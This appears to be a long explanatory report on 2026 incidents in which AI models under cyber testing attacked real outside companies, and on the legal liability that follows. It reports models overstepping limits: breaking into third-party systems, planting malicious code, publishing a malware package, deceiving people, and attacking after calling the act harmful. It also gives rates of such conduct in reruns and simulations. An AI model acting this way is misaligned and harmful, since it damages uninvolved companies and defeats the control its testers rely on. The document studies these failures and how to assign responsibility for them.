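Anthropic also tested other models from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23 percent of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in every rerun. The models all faced the same network fault, which suggests that the choice of model mattered a great deal. But the newer models did not always do better. Opus 5 almost never held back when tested from the point where the research model had begun attacking its target's neighbours.

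For a broader comparison, Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose solution lay outside the permitted systems. The company counted the runs in which a model did at least one severely harmful thing, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent and Opus 5 in 31 percent. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12 percent.

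Anthropic advises treating these rates with caution. An automated auditor ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed test would probably produce less of it. Nobody knows how often the same conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions, arise in normal use. In every run with severe harm, the model had concluded that something about the situation was fake. It was right, since the exercise was a simulation, and a model that plants malicious code in what it takes to be a simulation might refuse to do so on the real internet. Anthropic also relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

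The resampling results have a different weakness. Each rerun starts from a record in which a model has already been misbehaving for some time, so the rerun may continue that pattern. This could inflate the rates for every model, but it doesn't easily explain why Mythos 5 acknowledged signs that the target was real and then ignored them.

#### A decision made in training

Anthropic reviewed how it had trained its models and found no single cause of the biased reasoning, but it did find a decision that it now regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included tasks that it could not legitimately complete, and it was rewarded only if it accepted failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Anthropic left these tasks out of the second version's training because it doubted their quality and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Staff found the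 second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it even though it had scored slightly worse on alignment tests.

Anthropic now calls the removal a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. A later experiment supports this view. Starting from a half-trained Mythos 5, the company trained a version with a wider set of such exercises. On a 1-to-10 scale for biased reasoning, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

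Anthropic had also described milder forms of both faults in reports on its models published before the summer of 2026. In one test, a model called price-fixing unethical and then reasoned its way into doing it. But Anthropic had not foreseen that the faults would lead to attacks on outside companies, and its pre-release checks had not shown how severe they were.

### When the internet connection was deliberate

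The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the models internet access on purpose, so its tests help to separate the two explanations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that this was AISI's normal practice at the time. A misconfigured network therefore cannot explain the nine runs in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds, although the lack of rules for the open internet may have contributed.

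In August AISI did not yet know when the agent had realised that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then studied the worst case, Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code past an open-source volunteer, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Their method was close to Anthropic's. During long tasks, the test software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers added statements to this summary indicating that the volunteer was a real person with no connection to the test, then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it what it thought.

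After about four additions, Mythos 5 described the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not, but even after 16 it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 samples. An operator would normally put such an order in the prompt, where it might have more effect. Even so, the gap between Mythos 5's description of the attack and its actions is hard to explain by missing information.

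Other models had the same gap to a lesser extent. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the volunteer was real, just three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it reasoned more about whether somebody was testing its alignment.

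Developers also cannot count on newer models to behave better. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's new model carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did not use these findings to excuse its own test, and wrote in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

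### METR's investigations

Anthropic was assessing its own product, so outside confirmation would be valuable. By 9 September it had signed an initial eight-week agreement for METR to investigate all four Irregular incidents. METR could see records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who had permission to share confidential information. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

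Two other pieces of METR's work are easy to confuse with this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated 20 October, assessed part of a general risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The reviewers worked from that report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A few days earlier, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would get much the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as Anthropic's own staff. AISI is also giving METR its records of the British tests.

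METR published its investigation of OpenAI's case on 26 August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI without payment. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to find out how the software that scored their test worked. They also found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, which is a reason not to rely on such records alone. The agents' motive resembles that of the models in Anthropic's cases, which were also trying to succeed at a test.

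### What "autonomous" means in these cases

In August, UK AISI called the actions in its tests "autonomous". *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the Hugging Face attack as directed by no human. These descriptions are accurate in the sense that nobody at a developer or an evaluator picked the victims or approved the steps. The models chose whom to attack and how, over hours of work and sometimes more than a thousand actions.

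People gave the models their goal, which was to capture a flag. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that the models had any further goal or tried to evade oversight. People also removed the cyber safeguards and left the internet connection open. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened on an isolated network.

The models did not always choose their victims entirely on their own. The name Irregular chose led Opus 4.7 to one small company. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malware package where anyone could install it, but it did not choose the 15 systems that did. The research model, which scanned thousands of addresses, came closest to choosing its own target.

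Both explanations are therefore partly right about the Irregular cases. The open connection made the attacks possible, and the models' dispositions made them much more likely. The companies were responsible for both causes, Irregular and Anthropic for the network and Anthropic alone for the training. Whether anyone at either company had the state of mind that a crime requires is a separate legal question. But a finding that Mythos 5 acted recklessly does not clear Anthropic, which had seen milder versions of the same behaviour and left out training that would probably have reduced it.

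## Is it a crime when a model hacks a company during a test?

On the facts known so far, the hacks were probably not crimes under US federal law. The models guessed passwords, used other people's credentials and copied private data, all of which would be crimes if a person had done them on purpose. But the offences that fit best require that somebody intended to enter a computer without permission, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at a developer or at Irregular intended that. The case against OpenAI over Hugging Face is stronger than any case over Irregular's tests because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs, but it would still need a reading of the law that no court has adopted.

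### Who could be guilty?

Most crimes require both a prohibited act and a particular state of mind. Most ordinary US criminal statutes require the accused to have acted "knowingly". Just Security, an online legal journal, explains this as being aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal, even without knowing that it was illegal. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, mostly sets a higher standard, "intentionally", and carelessness does not meet either standard.

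In early August the news site TechCrunch asked lawyers who specialise in hacking cases whether an AI agent could count as a person with intentions. One of them, Ahmed Ghappour, said no, according to a Chinese summary of the interviews by iFeng (2026). The CFAA leaves a little room for argument because it defines a "person" to include companies and any "legal or other entity" (U.S. Code, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*). But even if a prosecutor could stretch "other entity" to cover a model, no court could fine or imprison it.

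A company can be a defendant, but courts judge its intent by the intent of the people who work for it. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, a company can be guilty of what its agents do on its behalf and within the scope of their jobs, but its guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", in the words of a 2009 appeals court decision. In the article's example, a hospital tells an AI agent to maximise its income without breaking the law. After some months, the agent starts to inflate the bills it sends to the government. That is fraud, but no human knew about it, and the staff were at worst negligent. A developer is in a similar position if its model attacks a third party while trying to capture a flag in a test.

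A court might get round this by finding intent in the model itself. Joe Patrice, in Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, points out that OpenAI's models were certainly trying to get into Hugging Face. He cites the scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who want the law to judge intent by how a system functions, not by whether it has a mind. If a court accepted that and also treated the model like an employee, a company could be guilty even if no human was. But Kiran Raj, the former Justice Department official, told Tucker that a model's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Those intentions might not even help a prosecutor in the Irregular cases, because Opus 4.7 usually said, when asked, that it had permission to be in the real company's systems, and Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

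### The offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The CFAA protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, including computers abroad if their use affects the United States. That covers practically every computer on the internet. Four of its offences could fit a model's break-in.

| Offence | What has to happen | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the damage | Longest sentence for a first offence |
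|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(a)(2) | Somebody obtains information from a protected computer | Intentional, without authorisation | No damage needed | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Somebody transmits code or a command that causes damage | No access needed, but the transmission must be knowing | Intentional | 10 years if it causes a listed harm, otherwise 1 |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Access causes damage | Intentional, without authorisation | Reckless | 5 years if it causes a listed harm, otherwise 1 |
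| Section 1030(a)(5)(C) | Access causes damage and financial loss | Intentional, without authorisation | None required | 1 year |

The aggravated cases under (a)(2) include hacking for commercial advantage and taking information worth more than $5,000. The listed harms under (a)(5) include losses of at least $5,000 within a year, damage to ten or more computers, physical injury and a threat to public safety. An offense under (a)(5)(A) that causes serious injury or death can bring an even longer sentence.

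"Damage" here means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A model that deletes a user's account has damaged data. If it only reads a database, it has probably not caused damage, but it has obtained information, which is enough for (a)(2). "Loss" is defined separately and covers the victim's reasonable costs, such as investigating the break-in and restoring the system.

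Three of the four offences start with intentional access without authorisation. Kerr writes in the *New York University Law Review* that most laws against unauthorised access require the accused to know both that they are accessing a computer and that they lack permission. A developer that runs a cyber evaluation intends its model to break into a practice target whose builder has agreed to the attack, so what the developer intends is lawful.

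The remaining offence, (a)(5)(A), does not require access. It fits the release of a virus, and it appears to fit what Mythos 5 did when it published a malicious package that 15 outside systems then ran. If running the package counts as damage, 15 systems is above the threshold of ten computers for the heavier sentence. But a prosecutor would have to show that somebody at Anthropic or Irregular knowingly caused the model to publish the package and meant it to do damage, and nobody has suggested that.

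### Could switching off the safeguards be a crime?

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, makes the best-developed argument for criminal liability. It relies on (a)(5)(B), the offence that mentions recklessness, which means going ahead despite a known risk. OpenAI took a model that was very good at hacking, told it to exploit software weaknesses, deliberately disabled the safeguards that would have stopped it, and left it a restricted connection to the outside world. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who does all this is disregarding a known risk.

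That is a plausible description of recklessness. A developer that switches off the safeguards knows how much then depends on the sandbox, as Anthropic has conceded. Patrice disagrees, comparing the practice to taking the brakes off a car for a crash test. Removing the safeguards is the normal way to measure what a model can do, and OpenAI tried to keep its models contained. But a normal industry practice can still be dangerous, and a crash test takes place on a closed track that somebody has checked.

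However, the word "recklessly" in this offence applies only to the damage. The prosecution must first prove that the accused intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, and disabling safeguards before a test does not prove that. Someone can be extremely careless about which computers a model might access without intending it to access them.

Cohen and colleagues draw on two earlier cases. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), Porsche had sent a remote software update that unexpectedly damaged a customer's vehicle, and a federal court in Georgia held that the customer had adequately alleged the intent the CFAA requires. But Porsche meant to send the update to the car, so the case helps against a company that enters a system on purpose and damages it by accident. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic meant to enter the affected companies' systems. The other case, about the Morris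 worm, needs a closer look because many people have drawn the same comparison.

### The Morris worm

On 3 August the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the CFAA. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), he wondered how the attack differed from the Morris worm, which was "also an experiment that escaped the lab".

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell when he wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to show how weak computer network security was. It got into machines through flaws in two common programs, through trusted connections between computers, and by guessing passwords. Morris designed it to spread without attracting attention. To keep copies from piling up on one machine, he made the worm check whether each computer already had one. But he also made it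 copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes", in case administrators programmed their machines to falsely give that answer. He badly underestimated how often the worm would make this check. After he released it on 2 November 1988, computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities, and dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. A court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

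In *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The Second Circuit disagreed. It held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, so it did not matter that Morris had never meant to crash anything. The provision has since changed, but the version the court interpreted resembled today's (a)(5)(C), which also requires intent only for the access.

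This helps prosecutors, because a developer could not defend itself by saying that it never meant to cause damage. Saying that no human picked the victims would not be enough either, since Morris wrote a program that found his.

But Morris deliberately released the worm onto the internet, using a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology so that nobody would trace it to Cornell, and he had designed it to enter computers where he had no account. The judges readily found that he intended the access. The developers and Irregular say they thought their models were attacking practice computers on a closed network. If Morris had been testing his worm on machines he believed were disconnected, and it had got out through a forgotten cable, the court's reasoning would have favoured him.

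The judges also explained that Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in (a)(2) in 1986. A Senate committee was worried about people who stumble into somebody else's files, and Congress wanted to punish deliberate intruders but not "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The legislators had human users in mind, but that phrase describes fairly well how the Irregular tests went wrong. *Morris* therefore helps the defence in these cases more than its outcome suggests.

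### Irregular's tests

The models in these tests did nearly everything the CFAA prohibits. Opus 4.7 obtained information from a real company's database, an act covered by (a)(2). It also changed records and deleted an account, which is damage under (a)(5). Whether the affected companies lost $5,000 is not public. Criminal liability depends on whether anyone at the developers or at Irregular had the required state of mind.

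Anthropic's staff apparently did not know that the model had internet access, since they wrote a prompt telling it that it had none. What Anthropic already knew about its models' faults, and its choices in training Mythos 5, could support a claim of negligence, and perhaps of recklessness, but they do not show that anyone intended a model to enter a stranger's computer. Much less is public about what staff at Meta, Google and OpenAI knew about the networks that Irregular had built for them, but nothing so far points to intent there either.

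Irregular built the networks, so it was in a better position to know about the open connection. If the anonymous source who spoke to Sabin is right that tests of this kind usually had internet access, some of Irregular's engineers may have known the models could get online. That would make the company look worse, but knowing that a model can reach the internet is different from intending it to attack a real business, and the engineers' usual check on company names suggests they did not intend this.

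Splitting the work between two companies makes prosecution even harder. Anthropic knew what its models could do, and Irregular knew how it had set up the network, but nobody at either company may have known both. The CFAA also punishes conspiracy, but that requires an agreement to commit one of its offences, and a contract to run a supposedly closed test is not such an agreement.

This could change if records showed that an employee watched a model attack a company, realised the company was real and let the run continue. No such evidence is public.

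### The attack on Hugging Face

Here OpenAI was both developer and evaluator, so all the relevant knowledge was inside one company. The exercises came from ExploitGym, a public set of hacking tasks, but according to Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier reprinted, ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running the test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July. It found that they had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the exercises, and had taken secrets and access tokens from its servers. This plainly counts as obtaining information. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace its credentials and hire forensic specialists, and these costs would count as loss.

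OpenAI also had more warning than anyone in the Irregular cases. Its staff had seen signs of trouble in May and again in early July. A paper on ExploitGym, published on 11 May with OpenAI employees among its sixteen authors, had already reported that models taking the test look for weaknesses other than the ones assigned to them. According to Voss's *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in that study, but 90 of them did not count because it had used a weakness other than the assigned one. Voss concludes that OpenAI itself had said this could happen. That goes a little far, because taking a shortcut within an exercise is milder than breaking into another company, but the paper did hint at the risk.

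More evidence has come from a civil lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. In one case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys. The complaint also lists earlier incidents at the software registry RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation. For a criminal case, the dates of the incidents would matter more than the number, because an escape that OpenAI discovered only in August is not evidence of what its staff knew in July.

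*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), by the law firm Alston & Bird, shows why this history could be important. It distinguishes a user who orders an agent to hack, a user who gives vague instructions that predictably lead to hacking, and an agent that does something nobody could reasonably have anticipated. Intent is easy to prove in the first situation and very hard in the last. But the firm's analysis of the last situation assumes that nothing similar has happened before. The firm writes that the answer could be different if the operator ignored warnings or disabled safety controls.

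Alston & Bird also raises wilful blindness, the rule that people who deliberately avoid confirming a fact can count as knowing it. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI preferred not to find out what its agents were doing. But wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, and Congress deliberately set a stricter standard than knowledge for access. OpenAI also tried to repair the package service in July before it resumed testing. Although the repair failed, the attempt means OpenAI was not deliberately ignoring the flaw.

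A prosecutor would probably have to argue that OpenAI restarted the tests knowing that its agents were practically certain to break into someone's systems, and that this knowledge amounts to intent. The public record shows that OpenAI took a serious risk, but not that a break-in was practically certain. A lawyer writing in Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* stated the defence that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

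### Carrying on after a warning

Warnings would also matter in future cases, depending on what they were about. Since July 2026 every large developer has known that a model under test may attack outsiders. Mishcon de Reya expects the next company in OpenAI's position to find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the result. This knowledge makes recklessness easier to prove, but it does not by itself prove intentional access, which remains the main difficulty with (a)(5)(B).

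An offence under (a)(2) becomes quite plausible once someone has a specific warning that the model's access is unauthorised and chooses to let it continue, even if the original break-in was an accident. For example, an engineer might see in the live logs that a model has entered a real company's database, and leave it running because the results are interesting.

A civil case offers some support. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity because Perplexity's browser, Comet, was logging into customers' Amazon accounts to shop for them. The customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. According to Alston & Bird, the court found Amazon likely to win on some of its claims and ordered a preliminary injunction, relying heavily on Perplexity's continued access after Amazon withdrew permission. The case is only a partial guide, because the injunction is on hold during an appeal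 and Perplexity intended its browser to enter Amazon's site from the start.

None of the developers' cases fits this pattern, because the developers say they learned of the break-ins only afterwards. Live monitoring, which is now widely recommended, would give a company the knowledge that could make it guilty, while a company that does not monitor would stay ignorant. The doctrine of wilful blindness exists partly to remove that advantage, but it would apply only to a company that deliberately avoided looking.

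### What prosecutors have said and done

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and other criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to "illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". This includes using AI agents to unlawfully obtain data that somebody then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

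An executive order can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first, but only Congress can change what counts as a crime, and the word "illegally" in this order requires an existing offence. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the order's effect when they say that it and the incidents together may have created criminal exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". Alston & Bird more accurately reads the order as a signal about enforcement that does not widen the CFAA. Patrice adds that OpenAI's agents did not use what they took to commit any further crime.

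Since May 2022, the Justice Department has also had a policy that its prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. This means accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, where the findings are used mainly to make that kind of system safer. The policy does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar) describes a call by 23 AI experts for legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. The experts thought it was unclear how laws like the CFAA apply to these testers.

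The policy fits the 2026 incidents badly. A researcher who probes a bank's website for flaws so that the bank can fix them is examining the computer he enters. The developers were examining their own models, and the companies those models entered had nothing to do with the research. A developer could say that its whole test was good-faith research and that it had tried to avoid harm. But it also says it never intended the access, and if that is true, it does not need the policy's protection.

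No criminal charge against a developer or an evaluator had become public by early December. Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it first noticed the intrusion, before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. Tucker reported that the FBI had not announced any investigation as of 24 September. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a Senate hearing that the bureau should go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". If the FBI follows that standard, it will not pursue any of the known test cases. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, saying that his department would investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law.

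None of the public investigations is criminal. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in July under the state's consumer protection laws (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. Senator Josh Hawley has opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). His use of that word has no legal effect, but documents from any of these investigations could show what OpenAI's staff knew.

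Lawyers disagree about whether prosecutors should act. According to a summary by the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), those interviewed by TechCrunch thought charges were unlikely unless a model had hit critical infrastructure, and one called the subject uncharted territory. The Next Web reports that Wired also described the law as less clear for a bot than for a person. Michael Zweiback, a former head of a cybercrime unit for federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, found a prosecution easier to imagine. He told Tucker that if an agent got loose and caused substantial damage, the Justice Department would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Sid Mody, another former cybercrime prosecutor, thought the law could go "a bunch of different ways".

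Patrice finds the likely outcome hard to accept, given how prosecutors have used the CFAA before. The programmer Aaron Swartz faced 13 felony counts for bulk-downloading academic articles he was entitled to read. It does seem unjust that a law broad enough to cover that might not reach a company whose software took over another company's servers. But Swartz intended to download the articles, and the CFAA is much narrower about the state of mind it requires than about what counts as unauthorised access.

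### The law in Britain and China

Britain's main hacking law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, has much the same structure. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something with the intention of accessing a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The person need not intend to access any particular computer, so a developer could not rely on the fact that nobody had chosen the victim, but the developer must still have intended unauthorised access to something.

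Mishcon de Reya argues that this was not true of the Hugging Face case. It also argues that the law is less clear about a company that is merely negligent or reckless in designing, containing or releasing such a system. The firm calls this a potential gap and asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm online.

Mishcon de Reya's analysis deals only with section 1. Section 3 does mention recklessness, but it leaves the same gap, at least where the people running a test believe that the model is attacking only practice machines. It covers anyone who does an act in relation to a computer, knowing that the act is unauthorised, and either intends to impair the computer's operation or its data or is reckless about whether this will happen. As in the American offence, recklessness is enough for the consequences but not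 for the intrusion itself. Causing an act counts as doing it, which would help prosecutors against someone who works through software, and they need not prove that any harm occurred. The maximum sentence is ten years, against two for section 1.

The AI Security Institute's tests illustrate the gap better than the Hugging Face attack does. AISI opened the connection on purpose, so it could not say that it believed its network was closed, and someone might well call it reckless to do this without live monitoring. But AISI had not permitted attacks on outsiders, and nothing suggests that its staff knowingly let an unauthorised act happen.

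Chinese law avoids the problem by making the company that operates an AI service responsible for keeping it secure, regardless of intent, according to You Yunting, the intellectual-property lawyer who wrote the Huxiu article. In You's view, OpenAI would have breached that duty when it lowered its safeguards for the test, and fines could range from 50,000 to 10 million yuan. These would be penalties for failing to protect a network, not convictions for hacking.

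## Who pays when a contractor's test harms an outside company?

A company can owe compensation for carelessness alone, so the lack of criminal intent matters much less in a civil case. If a model entered a company's systems during one of Irregular's tests, that company would have a good argument that both Irregular and the developer were careless, and under California law it could collect its whole loss from either of them. It would have more trouble proving a loss of the kind that courts compensate. No court has ruled on any of this. Campaign groups and state officials filed the lawsuits that followed the hacks, and none of them is seeking money for a victim.

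US law, particularly California's, matters most because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all have their headquarters in California. An affected company elsewhere might have to rely on the law of the place where the harm happened.

### Was the evaluator careless?

To win a negligence claim, an affected company must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused it a loss by doing so. The company doesn't need a contract with the defendant, which matters here because the affected companies had no dealings with anyone involved in the tests.

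The claim against Irregular is straightforward. It built a network for software instructed to attack, left that network connected to the internet, and in one scenario gave the fictional target a real company's name. Irregular could reply that nobody had seen a model do this before, and as of spring 2026 no developer had disclosed such a case. But courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Evaluators isolate their networks because a model might otherwise attack outsiders, so it would be hard for Irregular to argue that this kind of harm was unforeseeable.

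American courts often also compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Judge Learned Hand wrote this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs got into a real company's systems. At that rate, a batch of 5,000 runs would produce about 0.21 break-ins on average. If each break-in cost its victim a hypothetical $100,000, the expected harm would be about $21,000 per batch. An engineer can find an open connection by trying to load a public website from inside the network. The models got online in different ways, so Irregular would have had to test every machine and route, but even a full day of testing would probably cost much less than $21,000.

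The case for live monitoring is weaker, because an alarm that could tell real attacks from practice ones might have been expensive. Irregular could add that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had no real-time monitoring of its tests either. Following common practice helps a defendant but does not settle the matter. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held the owners of two tugs responsible after barges sank in a storm. The tugs lacked working radios, which would have brought them a warning, and the court did not accept the excuse that few owners supplied them.

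### The developer's own choices

A developer cannot excuse its own carelessness by pointing to its contractor's. Anthropic is the easiest developer to assess because it has published the most about what it did.

Removing the cyber safeguards was probably not negligent in itself, since developers have good reason to learn what a model can do without them. But it made network isolation more important, and Anthropic relied on Irregular for that isolation without checking it. Lowenstein Sandler notes that neither company knew about the open connection. In a negligence case, that ignorance is part of the alleged fault, because a quick test would have revealed the connection.

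The prompt may be the weakest part of the developer's defense. Anthropic wrote it and did not list the systems the model was allowed to attack. When Anthropic later reran the Opus 4.7 incident with an added operator note prohibiting access, the model stopped every time. Plaintiffs seldom have such direct evidence that a simple precaution would have worked. Anthropic could answer that it ran these experiments only afterwards, and that limiting targets seems pointless when everybody believes the network is closed. The second argument has some merit, but Anthropic had not tested whether the network was closed.

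For Mythos 5, a plaintiff could also rely on the training exercises that Anthropic left out and the milder faults it had already seen in its models. This would be a harder case to win because experts would have to explain to a jury how training affects behaviour, and Anthropic's reasons for leaving out the exercises did not look careless at the time.

Two careless acts can both cause the same harm, and one company's foreseeable negligence does not usually excuse another's. Anthropic might argue that Irregular's mistake was the real cause, but with the safeguards off, a containment failure was exactly what Anthropic had to guard against.

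Much less is public about OpenAI, Meta and Google. Their role may have been smaller than Anthropic's if Irregular wrote the prompts and ran the tests for them, as OpenAI's description of its own case suggests. The cybersecurity lawyer Ilia Kolochenko says that whoever deployed an AI agent is liable for it, according to *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026). That answer works for the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI did everything itself. In the Irregular cases, one company supplied the model and another ran it on its own network, so either might count as the deployer.

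An affected company could ask a court to order the release of documents showing who decided what. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to record every decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risk assessment, the containment they relied on and the names of the people who approved the decision. Such a record could show that a developer had taken care, or that it saw a risk and accepted it.

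### When a developer answers for its contractor

Even a careful developer might have to pay for Irregular's mistakes. Employers are liable for what their employees do at work, but someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence, because the contractor controls how it does the job and can best prevent accidents. Irregular is a separate company with several customers and its own engineers, so this general rule probably applies.

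The rule has several exceptions. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a client is liable for carelessly choosing a contractor. That exception doesn't fit, because Irregular had a strong reputation. A client is also liable if it keeps control over part of the work and uses that control carelessly. This exception fits Anthropic better, since it supplied the prompt and the test software, but it adds little to a claim that Anthropic was itself negligent.

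The exceptions for dangerous work matter more, because they can make a client liable even if it did nothing wrong. They go back to cases like *Bower v. Peate* (1876), in which an English landowner hired a contractor to rebuild his house. The digging removed the support of the house next door, and the landowner had to pay for the damage even though the contractor had promised to prevent it. American courts developed such cases into the rule that a client is liable for harm its contractor causes if the work is especially dangerous to others without special precautions. In *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993), the California Supreme Court explained that the rule means injured outsiders don't have to depend on the contractor's ability to pay.

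A hacking test looks like this kind of work. A model told to break into computers endangers strangers unless someone isolates it, and both companies knew that isolation was necessary. The rule does not cover a contractor's incidental slips, such as a builder dropping a hammer on a passer-by. But leaving the network open was hardly incidental, because isolation was the one precaution that made the job safe.

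The rule is hard to apply here for two reasons. Courts developed it for excavation, demolition and similar jobs, and no reported decision appears to have applied it to AI testing. The Restatement also limits the client's liability to physical harm, which in the ordinary sense does not include entering a database and copying its contents. Deleting records might count, if a court treats data as property.

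A stricter rule makes anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, liable even if everyone took reasonable care. Cyber evaluations probably don't qualify, because courts consider, among other factors, whether reasonable care could have removed the danger. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents, which makes it hard to justify applying the stricter rule, though it also makes negligence easy to prove.

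### Is a model under test a defective product?

Under product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Bystanders can sue as well as customers, which would help the affected companies. They would also avoid having to argue about what counts as careful testing.

Strict product liability fits these cases poorly because it applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product, and a developer that hands a model to its own evaluator has not put it on the market. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against Character.AI over the death of a teenager to go ahead, and treated the company's chatbot app as a product for claims about its design. But Character.AI had released that app to the public, whereas Anthropic's research model was never on sale. Anthropic did later sell Opus 4.7, but with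 the cyber safeguards it had removed for the test, so it could argue that the product it sells would not have caused the harm.

The affected companies would also have to show a defect. The test was meant to measure a model's skill at hacking, so the defect would have to be something else, perhaps the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in Mythos 5. Strict product liability also does not normally cover a business's purely financial losses.

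Europe's new Product Liability Directive won't help the companies in the Irregular cases either, although it expressly covers software. It applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, allows only individuals to claim, and excludes damage to data used for professional purposes. A person whose private files a model destroyed might have a claim one day.

### Civil claims under the hacking laws

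The CFAA, the federal hacking law, also lets victims sue for compensation. Cohen and colleagues think companies could use it to recover their losses by arguing that a developer was reckless or could have foreseen the attack. That is optimistic, because a victim must first show that the defendant violated the CFAA, and the offences that fit best require intentional access without authorisation. The victim only has to show that its case is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial, but the required state of mind is the same.

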